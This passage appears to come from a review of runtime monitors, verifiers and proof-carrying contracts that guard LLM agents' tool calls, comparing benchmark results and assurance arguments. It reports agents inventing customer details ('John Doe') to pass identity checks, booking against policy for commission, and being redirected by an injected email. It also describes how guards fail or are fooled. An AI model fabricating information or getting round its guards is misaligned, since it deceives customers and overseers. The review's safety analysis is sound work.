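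The original results don't support that summary. Sah and colleagues ran 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks from an earlier version of the same customer-service benchmark, three times each. In one setup, the model called tools directly. In another, the same model also planned each step and checked each proposed call against the company's policy. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, then the percentage completed safely.

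| Model and tasks | Without a verifier | With a verifier that has the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7%, 0.0% | 23.3%, 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2%, 0.0% | 21.5%, 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7%, 0.7% | 25.3%, 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9%, 2.6% | 5.5%, 2.9% |

Safe success was as rare or rarer without the verifier, so blocking cannot explain the low figures. These models completed few tasks under any arrangement and usually broke a rule in those they completed, although more than half of GLM-4-9B's few completed retail tasks had no violations.

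The verifier was also much weaker than Soteria's monitor. It was a language model and sometimes confused tools for checking a customer's identity with tools for changing an order. After three rejections in a row, the system carried out the agent's last proposal anyway, though this happened in only 28 runs.

The most common violation was using invented information. In one retail task, a customer who wanted to change a delivery address was reluctant to give personal details. The agent searched for a customer called John Doe with the postcode 12345, the search succeeded, and the benchmark counted the task as complete. This agent had no verifier, so the case does not fit Dantas and colleagues' explanation that agents invent information to get around a verifier that has blocked the proper route.

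A rule that only requires a successful identity lookup before any change would accept that run. Sah and colleagues propose a stricter check, in which ordinary code confirms that every identifier appeared earlier in the session. "John Doe" would fail because neither the customer nor a tool had supplied the name.

The 94% figure, which comes from GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks, is hard to interpret. The abstract describes it as a share of actions, but the introduction describes it as a share of runs. 93.7% of that model's retail runs contained invented or unsupported information, and the discussion mentions only three safety rejections in those runs. A verifier that caught nearly all violations should have made many more rejections and left far fewer violations.

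The other results give some evidence of how blocking affects task completion. Across the runs with a verifier, agents completed 21.3% of tasks when there were no rejections or tool errors, and 18.7% when there were rejections but no tool errors. The difference is small, and harder tasks may attract more rejections. The planning and checking also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of this finding "Very Low" on GRADE, a scale from medicine. They start at "High" and subtract a level for each of three weaknesses: there is only one study, it covers only one benchmark, and it gives no confidence interval for the 94% and 5% figures. The rating means further studies would probably produce substantially different numbers. That caution is fair, but the rating does not account for the failure of the study's own comparison to show a reduction.

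They give the same rating to the claim that monitors achieve 100% conformance in closed domains, but here the rating can mislead in the other direction. If a monitor sees every call and correctly blocks each one that would break a rule, no further study will find a violation of that rule. More studies are needed to find out whether monitors have bugs, whether the rules match what people want, and how many tasks agents still complete.

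Results vary on whether blocking stops agents from finishing their tasks safely. Agents completed slightly more tasks without violations under Agent-C, and almost as many permitted tasks under ContrAgent as they did without rules. Soteria greatly increased the number of customer-service tasks that Opus completed, but reduced the share completed on Toolathlon from 30.2% to 18.6%. Blocking can therefore reduce task completion, but there is no evidence that it generally prevents agents from finishing safely.

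### Making the agent prove each call safe

Soteria's monitor can enforce a rule only if a program can decide, when a call is made, whether the call would break it. For some requirements, such a rule is difficult to write. For example, it is easy to say that a car must not crash, but much harder to write a complete rule for when it may accelerate. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026), people state only what must always be true, and the agent has to supply a proof with each tool call that the call will keep it true.

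A program called the Airlock controls all the tools. When the agent requests a call, the Airlock works out what must be proved, checks the agent's proof of it in the Lean proof language, and runs the call only if the proof is correct. Checking a proof is routine, even though finding one may take a lot of work. The idea comes from proof-carrying code, a 1990s method in which a program arrives with a proof that it is safe.

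In their example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The agent may spend at most 2,000 euros, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7. The agency earns commission from a hotel rated 5, so the agent tries to book it. The Airlock requires a proof that the hotel's rating is at least 7. No valid proof exists, so the booking does not go through. If an email tells the agent to send the passport to another address, the Airlock blocks that in the same way. It does not need to detect the agent's motive or recognise the email as an attack.

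The statement the agent must prove is a weakest precondition, adjusted for what the agent can see. Let C be the contract's constraints and v the agent's current view of the state. To make a call, the agent must prove:

    for every state s that would look like v and satisfies C:
        the model of the tool covers this call from s, and
        every state that the call may pass through satisfies C

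For the refund agent, C is 0 ≤ refunded ≤ price. If the agent can see that the price is 300 and "refunded" is 100, the statement for refund(a) reduces to 0 ≤ 100 + a ≤ 300. If it cannot see "refunded", the proof has to cover every value from 0 to 300. Any positive refund violates C when "refunded" is already 300, so the agent cannot prove that a positive refund of any size is safe.

The requirement that the model covers the call prevents a vacuous proof. If the model described no effects for some call, "every state that the call may pass through satisfies C" would be trivially true, much as {false} S {Q} is true for any program S.

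The state may change while the agent looks for a proof. Suppose the price of a room can rise by up to 20 euros between consecutive control steps of the Airlock. A proof that must stay valid for three steps then has to show that the budget covers the current price plus 60 euros. If the agent takes longer than three steps, it needs a new proof.

### What the contract's guarantee assumes

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the constraints hold at every moment from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever the agent does. The argument is an induction like the one behind Hoare's while rule, with C as the invariant. The contract starts in a state that satisfies C, and each call or control step keeps C true. The theorem makes no assumption about the agent, but it does make four about everything else:

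| Assumption | How it could fail for refunds |
|---|---|
| The proof checker accepts only valid proofs | A bug in the checker lets through a false statement |
| The tool models cover everything that can happen during a call, including changes from outside | The bank returns money after a card dispute, and the model omits disputes |
| The Airlock's control routine starts the contract in a state that satisfies C, and keeps C true between calls | The routine waits while an outside event breaks the ceiling |
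| The Airlock runs as designed | A bug allows one proof to authorise two refunds |

The assumption about tool models raises the problem of card disputes again. If the shop leaves disputes out of the model, the agent can prove that a refund is safe, but the assumption is false, so the theorem does not apply. If the shop includes disputes in both the model and the ceiling, the agent cannot prove that any positive refund is safe without a commitment from the bank.

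The theorem is also about what the tools report, because Ciliberto and colleagues define a state as the readings that the tools would give. They state separately what else must be true for those readings to protect people in the world. For judgements with no formula, the two parties agree in advance on an expert, which may be a language model with a fixed prompt, and treat its verdict as the truth. The hotel proof therefore shows that the recorded rating is at least 7, but not that the family will like the hotel.

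The Airlock holds the agency's fee of 300 euros and pays it when the agent proves that the bookings are complete and the visa has been granted. The theorem does not guarantee that the agent will arrange the trip, but if 30 days pass without that proof, the Airlock returns the money to the family. To meet that deadline, the Airlock's control routine starts closing the contract on its own while there is still enough time, which a monitor that only blocks calls could not do.

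Ciliberto and colleagues list the design, its theorems and an implementation in Lean as their main contributions, but not a measurement of how often agents find the proofs they need. The Airlock blocks a safe call if the agent can't prove it is safe, so a weak prover would make the agent less useful but not less safe.

### Guards that have to see

The refund tool can read "refunded" and the price directly from a database. Many other guards depend on facts about the physical world, and determining those facts may require machine learning.

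Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, approach AI as engineers of safety-critical systems, where the usual standard is less than one failure in a billion demands. Testing alone cannot establish this because it would take about three billion runs without a failure. Engineers therefore also need to understand almost completely how the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such understanding infeasible for machine learning at present, and regard proposals for guaranteed safe AI as speculative. Like Foster, they would put simpler components around the AI to guard it.

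They point out, however, that a guard for a self-driving car must perceive other vehicles, which is difficult without machine learning. Suppose the guard brakes whenever the nearest obstacle is closer than the car's stopping distance. Engineers can prove that the guard compares the two distances correctly and sends the braking command. But if a neural network estimates the distance to the obstacle, the guard inherits the network's errors. If the network misses one pedestrian in 100,000 encounters, the guard fails to brake 10,000 times as often as the one-in-a-billion standard allows. And if the car's driving software uses the same network, it misses the same pedestrian, so the guard can't correct the software's mistake.

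Guards for language-model agents have the same weakness when they must interpret text or pictures. A shop might allow a refund only if the customer's photograph shows a broken item. Ordinary code can check that a photograph is attached, but another model must judge what it shows, and a customer may be able to fool that model with an edited picture.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest several ways to rely less on learned perception. Engineers can use different kinds of sensors and models, so that one may detect what another misses, or restrict the system to narrower operating conditions. They can also layer guards, so that a guard that uses machine learning has a simpler guard of its own, and the last layer consists of conventional components that engineers can fully understand. For a car, that last layer might be a speed limiter, which cannot detect pedestrians but can reduce the harm when every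 other layer has missed one.
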